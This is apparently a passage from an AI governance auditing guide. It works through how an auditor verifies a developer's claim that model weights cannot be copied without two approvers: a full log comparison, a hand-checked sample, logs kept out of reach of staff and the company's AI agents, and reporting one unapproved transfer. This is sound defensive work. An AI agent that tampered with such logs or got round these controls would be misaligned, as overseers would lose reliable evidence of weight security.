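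If the developer allows only a demonstration on a separate copy of the system, the auditor can conclude that the design works, but not that the real system does. After a full test with good results, the auditor could write, "The system blocked all 120 transfers that lacked a second approval, and approvers rejected all 14 requests that did not include a reason. We tested with a substitute file and did not handle the weights."

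#### Sustained

A program can compare all 1,200 transfers with the list of approved staff and flag any that did not involve two different people on the list. A random sample alone would not be enough, because someone can steal a model with a single transfer, and dozens of transfers could have broken the rule even if all 59 in a sample followed it.

The auditor also uses the sample of 59 transfers to test whether the approvals in the log are genuine. For each transfer, the auditor checks by hand that both people were at work, that the second had a reason to approve, and that the file went to the destination named in the request.

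The auditor also reads every change to the rule during the year and looks for periods when the log has no entries. The log should be stored where neither the staff who make transfers nor the company's AI agents can edit it. If either can, the auditor should compare the log with network records that a different team controls.

A good result would support this conclusion: "From 1 January to 31 December, all 1,200 recorded transfers had two approvers. We confirmed 59 of them against other records. This conclusion lapses if the developer changes the rule, adds a storage system or discovers a transfer missing from the log."

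Together, these checks would give roughly AAL-2 confidence in this one claim. The auditor has gathered direct evidence over a period of time but still assumes that the company is not running a hidden storage system or supplying false records.

Suppose the program finds that one night in August, during a system failure, an engineer moved a set of weights without a second approval. The transfer was legitimate and the weights never left the company. The control worked 1,199 times out of 1,200, but the developer had claimed that no single employee *can* copy the weights, and this engineer did. The auditor should report that the claim was false for that year, describe the August transfer, and record any repair separately with its date.
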